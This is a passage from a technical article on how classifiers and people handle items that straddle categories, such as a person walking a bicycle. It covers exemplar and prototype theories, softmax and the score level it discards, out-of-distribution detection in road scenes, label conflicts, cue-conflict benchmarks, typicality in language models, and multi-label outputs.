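| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.005 |

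The top-row item fits both classes and the middle-row item fits neither, but the ratio is 0.5 for both. Their total similarity differs, at $4e^{-1}$ against $4e^{-6}$, but the ratio discards that total, and so does softmax. The bottom row is more worrying, because its item resembles nothing in memory and is still assigned to A with probability 0.95, just for being closer to A than to B.

In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky uses the ratio of an item's similarities to the categories to predict which category people choose, and the total of those similarities to predict whether they think they have seen the item before. An even ratio with a high total means the item fits both classes, and a low total means it fits neither, whatever the ratio.

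The total should be interpreted with care because it grows with the number of stored examples. Roughly 600 examples at a distance of 6 produce the same total as four at a distance of 1. The total also measures fit only if similarity is the only evidence. *Similarity and dissimilarity as evidence in perceptual categorization* proposes a variant in which dissimilarity to the members of rival categories also counts in a category's favor. An item far from everything would then have plenty of evidence for every class.

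Nosofsky tested his proposal on the results of an experiment in *Concept learning and the recognition and classification of exemplars* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1977). Participants learned to sort cards describing fictional people into two clubs. Age, education and marital status each had four possible values, which the experimenters coded 1 to 4. A card with any 4 belonged to neither club. Otherwise, a card with more 1s than 2s belonged to Club 1, one with more 2s than 1s belonged to Club 2, and one with equal numbers of each could go in either. After 132 training cards, participants rated how sure they were that they had seen each of 28 test cards before and how sure they were of its club.

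People gave some of their most confident club ratings to the prototypes, 111 and 222, which were not among the training cards. They were most certain of having seen cards such as 112, which had appeared ten times. Some psychologists concluded that people store both individual cards and something more abstract. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns from stored cards alone, with one adjustable number. The rank correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.95 for the clubs and 0.94 for recognition. However, half of the 108 participants had read about the prototypes before training. MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* that the published ratings pool both groups.

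Two of the test cards match the worked example. Card 132 could be in either club and card 444 in neither, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for Club 2 both times. Their total similarities are 13.86 and 1.24. People rated them 1.13 and −0.92 on a scale where positive numbers mean "seen before", so the ratings follow the same order as the similarities. But the model predicts that 444 will be the least familiar card, whereas people were much surer that 333 was new. Nosofsky suggests that they may have paid special attention to the value 4, since a single 4 was enough to determine the answer.

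The model predicts 0.5 for card 444 because it compares only the two clubs. With Nosofsky's fitted value, the card's total similarity to the training cards is 1.24. The 102 cards without a 4 contribute 0.18 of that, and the 30 "neither" cards contribute the rest. If "neither" competed as a third class, 444 would go there with a probability of about 0.86, because people had seen other cards with 4s. A card with three new values would be equally far from all 132 cards, so its probability of "neither" would be only 30/132, or 23 percent. Its total similarity would also drop to 0.23. A "neither" class therefore catches the kinds of outsider that were in its training set, while a low total similarity can also flag new kinds.

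Nosofsky also used summed similarity to a single class to explain judgments of typicality. In a 1982 experiment by Lyle Bourne, geometric figures with exactly one of two critical features always belonged to a category, while figures with both belonged only some of the time. In the condition where figures with both features belonged three-quarters of the time, people chose them as the better example in 71 percent of comparisons with one-feature figures. Yet people put the two-feature figures in the category only 79 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for the one-feature figures. Nosofsky explains this difference by assuming that typicality depends on similarity to the category's own members and not on similarity to rival categories. His predictions missed some details but accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the typicality choices.

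A compound entity may behave like Bourne's figures with both features. For example, a person walking a bicycle can be quite similar to known cyclists and still be classified as a pedestrian.

### The pet-fish problem

Some things fit a combination of categories better than they fit either one. In 1981, Osherson and Smith gave the example of a guppy, which is a poor example of a pet, since most pets are warm and furry, and a poor example of a fish, but an excellent pet fish. They used it against fuzzy logic, Lotfi Zadeh's 1965 system for reasoning with degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, membership in a combination is the smaller of the two memberships:

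$$M_{\text{pet fish}} = \min(M_{\text{pet}},\, M_{\text{fish}})$$

If a thing's score in a combined category is the lower of its scores in the two parts, a guppy that scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish cannot score more than 0.3 as a pet fish. The same rule makes someone who is a cyclist to degree 0.5 "a cyclist and not a cyclist" to degree 0.5, although most logicians would call that contradiction false.

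Osherson and Smith relied on intuition for their guppy example, but in later experiments people did not rate guppies or goldfish as more typical of pet fish than of fish. Other combinations of categories show the effect better, so the problem remains.

Hampton proposes that people build a new prototype from the attributes of both categories, settling any conflicts between them, rather than calculating with the two scores. Pets live in the home and are warm, while fish live in the ocean and are cold. The prototypical pet fish lives in the home, like a pet, and is cold, like a fish, so a guppy matches the prototype well.

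Hampton found evidence that people combine categories in roughly this way. He had separate groups judge whether things like castles, tents and phone boxes were buildings, dwellings, or "buildings that are dwellings". Items often got more yes answers for the combination than was logically possible given the answers for each category alone. People also departed from logic with "or". No one called mushrooms fruit and 60 percent called them vegetables, but everyone accepted them as "fruits or vegetables". Hampton suggests that people merged the two categories into something like fresh produce.

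On this view, something can score low for each of two classes and still fit their combination very well. Someone pushing a bicycle may be a poor example of a pedestrian and of a cyclist but a perfect example of a person walking a bicycle. The combined category takes its speed from pedestrians and its wheels from cyclists. A developer could not calculate the fit from the two class scores, and would have to find out which attribute the combination keeps wherever the two classes conflict, for instance by collecting examples of the combination.

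In 1995, Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, who work on the formal semantics of natural language, separated membership from typicality. On their account, an untypical pet can still be fully a pet. A guppy is clearly a pet and clearly a fish, so it is clearly a pet fish, but how typical a pet fish it is needs a separate explanation.

On one account, a borderline item's degree of membership is the proportion of completions that put it inside the category. A completion is an acceptable way of drawing a sharp line through the unclear region. If Alma is an adult in 60 percent of completions, she is an adult to degree 0.6. No completion makes her both an adult and not an adult, so the contradiction gets degree zero, as it should.

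Completions can also represent how classes are related. Suppose a person with a bicycle counts as a pedestrian in six completions out of ten and as a cyclist in four. If the labelling rules make the classes exclusive and every completion picks one, "pedestrian or cyclist" is true to degree 1 and "both" to degree 0. If the rules allow overlap, "both" could be true in as many as four completions. The scores are 0.6 and 0.4 either way, so we can't use them to tell whether a system has met a borderline case or a compound entity, and someone has to specify whether the classes may overlap.

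Hampton objects that completions need an ordering. Alma can be ranked by age, but no single scale explains why a tomato should count as a fruit in more completions than an olive. He thinks only similarity can provide the ordering, which would make membership depend on the same thing as typicality. Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Graded Membership*, see no conflict, because they read Kamp and Partee as already requiring completions to respect similarity to the prototype.

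### Which model the evidence favors

Much of the evidence from everyday categories fits both prototype and exemplar models. Hampton points out that his threshold works with either measure of similarity. Exemplar models also predict people's success at classifying prototypes they had never seen, once a major argument for prototype models, because a prototype usually lies close to many stored members.

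Medin and Schaffer designed experiments in which prototype and exemplar models make different predictions. In one, people learned to classify geometric figures with four two-valued features, written here as strings of 1s and 0s. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 is easier to classify than 1010. But 1010 differs by only one feature from two other items in A and none in B, whereas 1110 differs by only one feature from one other item in A and two in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar model gives 1010 a 0.85 probability of being classified as A, and 1110 only 0.71. People did better on 1010. This is good evidence for the exemplar model, though there were so few items that people could practically learn them individually.

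Practice may change which model fits better. In a 1998 experiment, David Smith and Paul Minda taught 16 people to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories. Each category included one exception that looked much more like the other category's prototype. People misclassified the exceptions at first, as a prototype model predicts. They began to get them right about halfway through the 560 trials, when they could have memorized the exceptions.

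MacLellan and colleagues reproduced this shift with Cobweb, a program that arranges what it learns in a tree. Single examples are at the tips of the branches and summaries are at the forks, so the program can use both. They also simulated the Hayes-Roth experiment. Cobweb gave the highest probabilities to the untrained prototypes, then to cards one feature away, then two, which is the order of people's ratings. It also gave higher recognition scores to cards it had seen more often, although it underrated the prototype of Club 2.

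These results show that one system can behave both ways, but they are weaker evidence that people work like Cobweb. MacLellan and colleagues used a different smoothing parameter for each set of materials, with 1 for the Hayes-Roth cards, 0.1 for Medin and Schaffer's figures and 2 for the nonsense words. When the parameter was below 0.6, the program classified even the exceptions correctly from the first stage, and the shift disappeared.

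The Hayes-Roth experiment also has a limitation for studying entities that straddle categories. People could answer "neither" during training, but at the test they could only rate Club 1 against Club 2. They leaned towards Club 2 for card 444, which belonged to neither, and we can't tell from the data how often they would have rejected both clubs if allowed.

Defenders of exemplar models have answered many findings that seemed to require prototypes or rules. In *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen explain a range of these findings with a single exemplar model by letting similarity change with circumstances. In *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, Hu and Nosofsky (2022) respond to an experiment in which people never saw the same training pattern twice, which had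 been presented as a severe challenge to exemplar models. A model that can adjust its similarities can explain more findings, but it is also harder to refute.

Kamp and Partee's account makes more specific predictions when the space is known. Douven and colleagues tested it on colors between blue and green. They first asked people which shades were typical, then calculated how blue the others should be. Suppose that shades lie on a line, with typical greens at 1 and 3 and typical blues at 9 and 13. There are four ways to pair a green with a blue, and for each pair, a new shade counts as the color of whichever is nearer. A shade at 7.5 is nearer to the blue in three pairs and nearer to the green in one, so it is blue to degree 0.75.

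The predictions matched people's choices between "blue" and "green" quite well without fitting. An exemplar model would have had seven numbers to fit, though Douven and colleagues did not run that comparison. The match was worse when people used a slider to rate how blue a shade was, partly, they think, because people avoid the ends of a scale. Color is also a favorable case, since researchers have measured its space in detail and nobody has done that for road users. The good match also came from a task with only two answers, and people who were free to name the colors would probably have called some of the shades turquoise or purple.

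## What a forced single label discards

A system that must give a single label, and has no label for turquoise, has to call it blue or green. Some information about an input is lost even before the system picks, because softmax removes the overall level of the scores and annotators reduced each scene in the training images to one class.

### Two inputs with the same probabilities

Suppose a network has three classes: pedestrian, cyclist and car. A person walking a bicycle might get raw scores of 6, 6 and 0, because the image has many features of pedestrians and many of cyclists. A mattress on the road might get 0, 0 and −6, because it has few features of any class.

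| Input | Raw scores | Softmax probabilities | Entropy | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking a bicycle | 6, 6, 0 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.70 | 6.69 |
| Mattress | 0, 0, −6 | 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The probabilities are the same because each of the mattress's scores is exactly 6 lower. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

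$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The table's last column gives the logarithm of the summed exponentials, or log-sum-exp, which keeps the constant:

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j + c} = c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It plays the same role as total similarity in the exemplar model. The forced label contains even less information than the probabilities. In an exact tie like this one, the label depends on a detail such as the order of the classes in the program, so the mattress could be labeled a pedestrian.

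Log-sum-exp would be a good measure of how familiar an input is if networks reliably gave foreign things low scores. But the training objective doesn't require this. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log p_y = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

Adding a constant to every score raises both terms of the loss by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. If a network does give mattresses low scores, that is a by-product of the features it has learned, and developers have to test for it.

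### Ambiguous and foreign objects on the road

Some of the first methods for finding foreign objects in road scenes used the entropy of the softmax probabilities. They assumed that a network spreads its probability over many classes when given an object of a kind that was not in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a review of these and later methods, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) point out that an ambiguous object from a known class can also have high entropy. Entropy is therefore a reliable sign of a foreign object only when the scene contains no ambiguous objects, which is true of few city streets.

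Shoeb and colleagues also ran a comparison on a network that sorts each pixel of an image into one of the 19 Cityscapes classes. They tested it on two sets of road photographs containing obstacles outside those classes, such as lost cargo. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A score of 100 would mean every pixel of a foreign object ranked as more anomalous than every other pixel.

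| Measure of foreignness | SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle Track | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw score (low means foreign) | 42.73 | 60.19 |
| Softmax entropy | 42.73 | 36.87 |
| Softmax entropy, after training with pasted-in foreign objects | 81.51 | 85.42 |

The largest raw score, like log-sum-exp, keeps the constant that softmax removes. It was far better than entropy on LostAndFound but no better on the Obstacle Track, where it led only on a measure that counts whole objects instead of pixels. Shoeb and colleagues conclude that unnormalised scores significantly outperform the largest softmax probability, but for this network they print results for entropy instead. The Obstacle Track includes night and snow scenes unlike the Cityscapes training images. Raw scores may fall for ordinary objects too in those scenes, which would make foreign objects harder to pick out.

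Log-sum-exp has a mixed record as well. PEBAL, a method built on it, scored less than 5 on the Obstacle Track, even though its developers also trained it with foreign objects.

The last row of the table shows a much larger gain. For this method, the developers paste objects from another image collection into street scenes and train the network to spread its probability over all the classes for those objects. An even split over 19 classes has an entropy of $\log 19 \approx 2.94$, while an even split between pedestrian and cyclist has only 0.69. Entropy can then separate the mattress from the person with the bicycle, if the mattress resembles the pasted objects enough for the network to spread its probability widely. The extra training also made the network about 2 percentage points worse at outlining the known classes.

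These benchmarks score only the road area, so a network can do well by telling obstacles from asphalt, and its tendency to mistake an unusual cyclist for a foreign object is hardly tested. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this mistake a common weakness of detectors trained with pasted-in objects. Such detectors often flag known classes that are rare in the training data, and bicycles are much rarer there than road or sky.

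Hölle and colleagues leave the original network as it is and add a small classifier that decides whether each pixel is known or foreign. It outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, $e_{\text{known}}$ and $e_{\text{foreign}}$, from which they calculate both a probability and a measure of missing evidence called vacuity:

$$p_{\text{foreign}} = \frac{e_{\text{foreign}} + 1}{e_{\text{known}} + e_{\text{foreign}} + 2} \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{2}{e_{\text{known}} + e_{\text{foreign}} + 2}$$

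If there are 9 units of evidence on each side, the probability is 0.5 and the vacuity is 0.1. With almost no evidence on either side, the probability is still 0.5 but the vacuity is close to 1. Vacuity therefore distinguishes two situations that have the same probability, as log-sum-exp does in the earlier example. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method had a false positive rate of 2.5 percent and an average precision of 90.91 percent. But it only decides whether an input is known or foreign, so if it correctly accepts the person with the bicycle as known, the original network still has to choose between pedestrian and cyclist.

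### How labels set the boundary before training

That choice depends on the annotators' rules. Someone on a scooter is a "rider" under the Cityscapes rules but a "Pedestrian with Object" under Scale AI's guidelines. Either way, the training file normally stores the decision as a *one-hot label*, a list of numbers with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class.

When two such labels conflict, they push the network's scores in opposite directions. At each step, training changes the raw score of class $k$ in proportion to $y_k - p_k$, where $y_k$ is the 1 or 0 in the label and $p_k$ is the network's current probability. Suppose the network gives someone on a scooter 0.5 for rider and 0.5 for pedestrian. An image labelled "rider" pushes the rider score up by 0.5 units, and a nearly identical image labelled "pedestrian" pushes it down by the same amount.

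If the network cannot tell the images apart, and a share $q$ of them have the label "rider", the pushes balance when

$$q(1 - p) = (1 - q)\,p$$

If a developer pools 3,000 scooter images labelled under the Cityscapes rules with 1,000 labelled under Scale AI's, and merges "Pedestrian with Object" into "pedestrian", the network will settle at a probability of 0.75 for "rider", the share of images with that label. That share depends on how many images each team supplied, not on how much scooter riders resemble cyclists. If the two teams also used different cameras, the network may learn to apply one rule to each camera's images, and then it will give confident predictions for both.

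A single rule removes the contradiction but creates a steep boundary. Suppose two video frames, a tenth of a second apart, show someone getting onto a bicycle, and the rule's cut-off falls between them. The first frame is labelled pedestrian and the second cyclist. A network that gives both frames the same probabilities has a combined loss of at least $2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$. To bring the loss close to zero, the network must detect the small difference between the frames and switch from near certainty in one class to near certainty in the other. People's yes answers rise gradually with typicality in Hampton's data. Soft labels, which record how annotators divided, would let the network learn a similarly gradual change.

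One-hot labels also contain no information about which classes are similar. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. If a person walking a bicycle is labeled "pedestrian", a network that gives 0.6 to pedestrian and 0.4 to cyclist has the same loss (0.51) as one that gives 0.6 to pedestrian and 0.4 to car, even though "cyclist" is partly right and "car" is wrong. A network may still learn that pedestrians and cyclists are alike, because their images share features, but the loss does not reward this.

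### Forced choices about hybrid images

Researchers have tested forced choices more directly on hybrid images made for the purpose. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. They found that people mostly labeled these images by shape, whereas convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, mostly labeled them by texture. This became a popular example of how image recognition differs between networks and people.

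The benchmark has 1,280 of these images, and its shape bias score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out, a network that names the shape 8 percent of the time and the texture 2 percent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 percent.

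The label also depends heavily on which answers are allowed. The networks choose among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the benchmark uses only a preselected subset of them. If a network's top three classes are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit isn't in the subset, its answer becomes "cat".

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on a group of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. With the full list, the networks named the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. With the restricted list, the figures rose to 20 and 30 percent. By these averages, the shape's share of the matching answers rose from 16 to 40 percent, although the images and networks were the same. Much of the apparent preference between shape and texture comes from the list of permitted labels.

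In many of the hybrids, it is also hard to recognize either the shape or the texture. In one with the shape of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant, the shape is unrecognizable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the benchmark's images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture. Such an image is a poor stand-in for one of a person walking a bicycle, where both the person and the bicycle are easy to see.

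Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage with networks. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have favored shape. Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict images with ordinary photographs and removed one kind of information at a time, for instance by smoothing away texture or by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them to destroy shape. Their 20 human participants could also answer "not clear".

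A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, kept 80 percent of its normal accuracy when texture was removed from the images. When small squares of each image were shuffled, which destroys local shapes such as the outline of an ear, it kept 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. Newer training methods raised the network's 28 percent to 62 percent. So a network may pick texture when shape and texture conflict in a hybrid image, because texture is more prominent there, and still depend mainly on local shape in normal photographs.

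Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images and scores a network by how high it ranks the correct class. A correct class ranked first scores 1 point, second 1/2, and hundredth 1/100. On this benchmark, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, or practically none, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Because each image contains a single cue, the new benchmark no longer tests hybrids. Its scoring would still suit things that fall between classes, since a network that ranks pedestrian first and cyclist second for the person with the bicycle would get credit for both.

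The newest results cover vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image networks on new cue-conflict pictures. Standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language moved markedly towards shape. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They found a statistically significant preference in only one version with the old benchmark, but a shape preference in all three with the new one. They also found a shape preference in DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, so a model can develop this preference without them. All these tests were of image encoders, and a chatbot that uses such an encoder might answer differently, especially if it is allowed to describe both parts of the hybrid.

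### Typicality inside language models

If a trained model has no internal gradations of typicality, changing its output format won't add them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gradations in over 40 language models. The researchers assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies and McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment, along with people's typicality ratings.

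Researchers sorted each model's embeddings of the items, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, into clusters. They then compared the clusters with human categories, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55 across the models. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger.

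Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the cosine similarity between an item's embedding and the embedding of its category's name. If a model represents robins as more typical than penguins, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. The rank correlation between these similarities and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and BERT had the highest at 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

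Models that answer questions about typicality do much better. Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked the February 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate the typicality of items in 11 categories from 1 to 7. Its ratings correlated on average at 0.64 with those of younger adults and 0.60 with those of older adults. On a separate set of Dutch norms, translated into English, the average was 0.58. Each Dutch category had been rated by 28 people, and ChatGPT agreed with the group average slightly less well than a typical participant did. When the researchers repeated the questions a few days later, the two sets of ratings had correlations of about 0.85, similar to what Barsalou had found for people tested a day apart.

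The averages hide large differences. For the Dutch norms, the correlation was 0.85 for fruit and 0.79 for vehicles but only 0.19 for birds.

Embeddings and answers can differ because a cosine compares two points in one layer, while an answer depends on the whole network and on a question that specifies the category and the scale. The model's training text may also include discussions of typical birds, or even published typicality ratings, which the model could use to answer without placing "robin" especially close to "bird".

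The cosine is also a questionable test of typicality. On Rosch and Mervis's account, a typical item shares attributes with other members of its category. The cosine instead measures an item's closeness to the word "bird", which also appears in sentences about bird flu and bird feeders. Ambiguous item names can cause trouble too, although Shani and colleagues found few in their data. A 2023 study by Renner and colleagues, which Heyman and Heyman describe, clustered embeddings of words in context to separate meanings such as orange the fruit and orange the color. Its best predictors reached an average correlation of 0.55 on the English norms, against 0.63 for ChatGPT's answers on the same kind of correlation, though for birds the method did better than ChatGPT. Renner and colleagues could choose the best of several predictors, which makes their result look better, but it still suggests that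 embeddings contain more typicality information than a simple cosine recovers.

Asking a model in words doesn't always reveal finer gradations. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how strongly different words carry implications, as when "some" often implies "not all". Verbal questions often produced clear differences between words with Flan-T5 models, but Qwen models' answers were sometimes nearly the same for every word, and the probabilities read directly from the Qwen models varied only weakly. A result that shows little difference between words may therefore come from how researchers question a model.

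### Newer tests of language models

*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) ranked items by GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings in five languages and compared the rankings with how often native speakers had named each item as an example of its category. The average correlations were 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese. The Portuguese figure is hard to interpret because the human data came from children, while the prompt told the model to answer as a 35-year-old. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain the differences between languages, since French had a higher correlation than English but made up an estimated 3 percent of the text, compared with 28 percent for English.

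Researchers need unpublished data to rule out that the norms were in a model's training data. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of everyday things, such as kinds of glass or dog, and tested the models before releasing the lists. For each category, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence like "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" than to the same sentence about the kind people named least readily. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, did so in 61 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how many kinds people had listed, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better when the two kinds differed widely in how readily people named them, as one would expect if it represented typicality as a matter of degree.

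All these typicality results come from models released before 2026, so current systems may do better. Two studies from 2026 test related abilities. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models how common a feature is in a category and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. These judgments are close to the attribute counts that Rosch and Mervis used to explain typicality. Over 64 statements, individual models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 on the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 on the second. Averaging several models' ratings raised the correlation to at least 0.73 on both.

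*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared models with human annotators on the emotions expressed in short texts. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 for realization. Models did better on emotions that the wording makes obvious. As the title indicates, they reproduced people's labels better than the uncertainty behind them, so a model can choose the same label as most annotators and still predict poorly how divided they were.

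### Typicality and similarity in vision models

For driverless cars, gradations in image models matter more than those in language models. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) uses them to catch mistakes by models like CLIP, which assign each image the label whose text embedding is closest. These models can give a wrong label a high score. Lin and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the image embeddings of each class's training examples, used it to calculate how typical a new image was of its assigned class, and combined the result with the model's usual confidence.

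The combination detected errors better than the alternatives on all five datasets, and ten images per class were enough. The distribution is like a prototype that also records how much the members vary, as people seem to do for pizzas and quarters. However, before combining the two measures, Lin and colleagues put the typicality scores through a softmax across all classes. This again removes the scores' overall level, so an image far from every class can get a high score for the nearest one. The method is therefore better suited to catching mix-ups between known classes than to detecting foreign objects.

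Training can also bring an image model closer to human judgments of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. They first adjusted one model to imitate a modest set of these choices. They then used that model to produce graded judgments for a very large number of new triplets, and trained other vision models on those judgments.

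They tested the models on new human choices at three levels. Some triplets mixed broadly different categories, some came from within a single category, and some had two images from one class and one from another.

On the triplets that tested class boundaries, image classifiers trained in the usual way were already close to the limit set by human disagreement. On the broad triplets, the models agreed with people only 36 to 57 percent of the time before additional training, where chance is 33 percent. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. One-hot labels would be expected to produce this pattern, because they reward a network for separating lizards from fruit but not for placing lizards nearer to other animals. After the additional training, agreement on the broad triplets rose to between 66 and 69 percent. Gemini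 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models that handle both text and images, did about as well as the better models without that training, or slightly better.

The treated models' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured it as the entropy of the similarities within each triplet and compared it with how long people took to answer. On the broad triplets, the correlation was at most 0.18 before the treatment and about 0.5 after it. Rosch had found that people also take longer to judge atypical members of a category, so response times might be useful for training models on straddling entities. But the triplet task also forces a choice. Shown a pedestrian, a cyclist and a person walking a bicycle, people would have to exclude one of the three and could not answer that the person walking the bicycle belongs partly with each of the others.

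## Giving an entity partial or multiple membership

In conversation, people don't have to choose one class. They can call a penguin "sort of a bird" or a tomato "technically a fruit". The linguist George Lakoff, who studied such phrases in the early 1970s, called them hedges. He observed that "sort of a bird" sounds more or less true of a penguin but false of a robin, which is simply a bird, and of a cow, which isn't one. Most people would still agree that a penguin is fully a bird, so the hedge can mark an atypical member as well as a partial one.

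Zadeh's fuzzy sets allow partial membership by giving each entity a degree of membership in a set. A degree of membership differs from a probability. A glass with a 50 percent chance of being full is either full or not, while a glass that is full to degree 0.5 is half full.

### Three meanings of an even split

An output of 0.5 for each of two classes can have three meanings.

- *Either class, with equal chance.* Exactly one class is correct, and the evidence doesn't favor either. The blurred figure at the end of a dark street is an example. A closer look would move one number to 1 and the other to 0.
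- *Half of each.* The thing belongs to each class to degree 0.5, as the person gliding with one foot on a pedal might. A closer look would leave the numbers where they are.
- *Fully both.* Both classes apply without reservation, as "person" and "bicycle" do to a picture of someone walking a bicycle. The numbers ought to be 1 and 1, but a system whose outputs must sum to one can give at most 0.5 to each.

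Softmax is such a system, so it cannot represent "fully both". It can produce the right numbers for "half of each", but what they mean depends on training. As with the scooter images, a network trained on one label per image learns to output each class's share of the labels. An output of 0.5 then estimates the chance that the next annotator will choose that class over the others, not the degree to which the entity belongs to it. A developer who wants 0.5 to mean half-membership has to supply training targets that represent degrees of membership. Even then, a blurred image of an ordinary cyclist may get the same output as a sharp image of the glider.

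The either-or meaning covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* compares the first to doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who confidently contradict each other. Adjusting the two separately improved the probabilities that a group of networks gave in text classification. But neither kind of uncertainty expresses that a patient has both illnesses.

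To express that, a system needs a separate yes-or-no output for each class. The usual choice is the sigmoid function, which turns one raw score into one probability without looking at the other scores:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

The table compares it with softmax for a system with two classes.

| Raw scores | Softmax | Separate sigmoids | Natural interpretation of the sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
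| 3, 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.95 | both classes |
| 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | unclear |
| −3, −3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.05, 0.05 | neither class |

The training objective changes as well. If $y_k$ is 1 when class $k$ applies and 0 when it doesn't, the loss for one image is

$$-\sum_k \big[\, y_k \log p_k + (1 - y_k) \log (1 - p_k) \,\big]$$

Adding a constant to every raw score now changes the loss, so training determines their overall level, which softmax leaves undetermined. However, annotators must be allowed to choose more than one class per image. Otherwise, the network will learn that "pedestrian" excludes "cyclist", whatever output function it uses.

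In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) built a small system of this kind for images of up to two overlaid handwritten digits in different colors. A separate network for each digit from 0 to 9 classified it as present or absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system found on average only 58.8 percent of an image's digits. Separate outputs make the answer "both" possible, but the networks still have to recognize each part.

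The middle row of the table is still ambiguous, because sigmoid outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 could represent half-membership in each class or doubt about whether each class applies. If they represent doubt, they also don't give the probability that both classes apply, which again depends on whether the classes can overlap. A developer who needs that probability can add a separate output for the combination.

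### Training on people's disagreements

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) made soft labels a well-known alternative to one-hot labels. The study used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Over 2,500 people each assigned one of the ten classes to each of 200 images, which produced 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. If 30 of 50 people chose "cat" and 20 chose "dog", the soft label is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog.

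Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on these soft labels and, for comparison, on the usual one-hot labels. They tested the networks on other images, some quite unlike the training images. The most distant set, ImageNet-Far, included gazelles labeled as deer and zebras labeled as horses.

| Test images | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, soft | Cross-entropy, one-hot | Cross-entropy, soft |
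|---|---|---|---|---|
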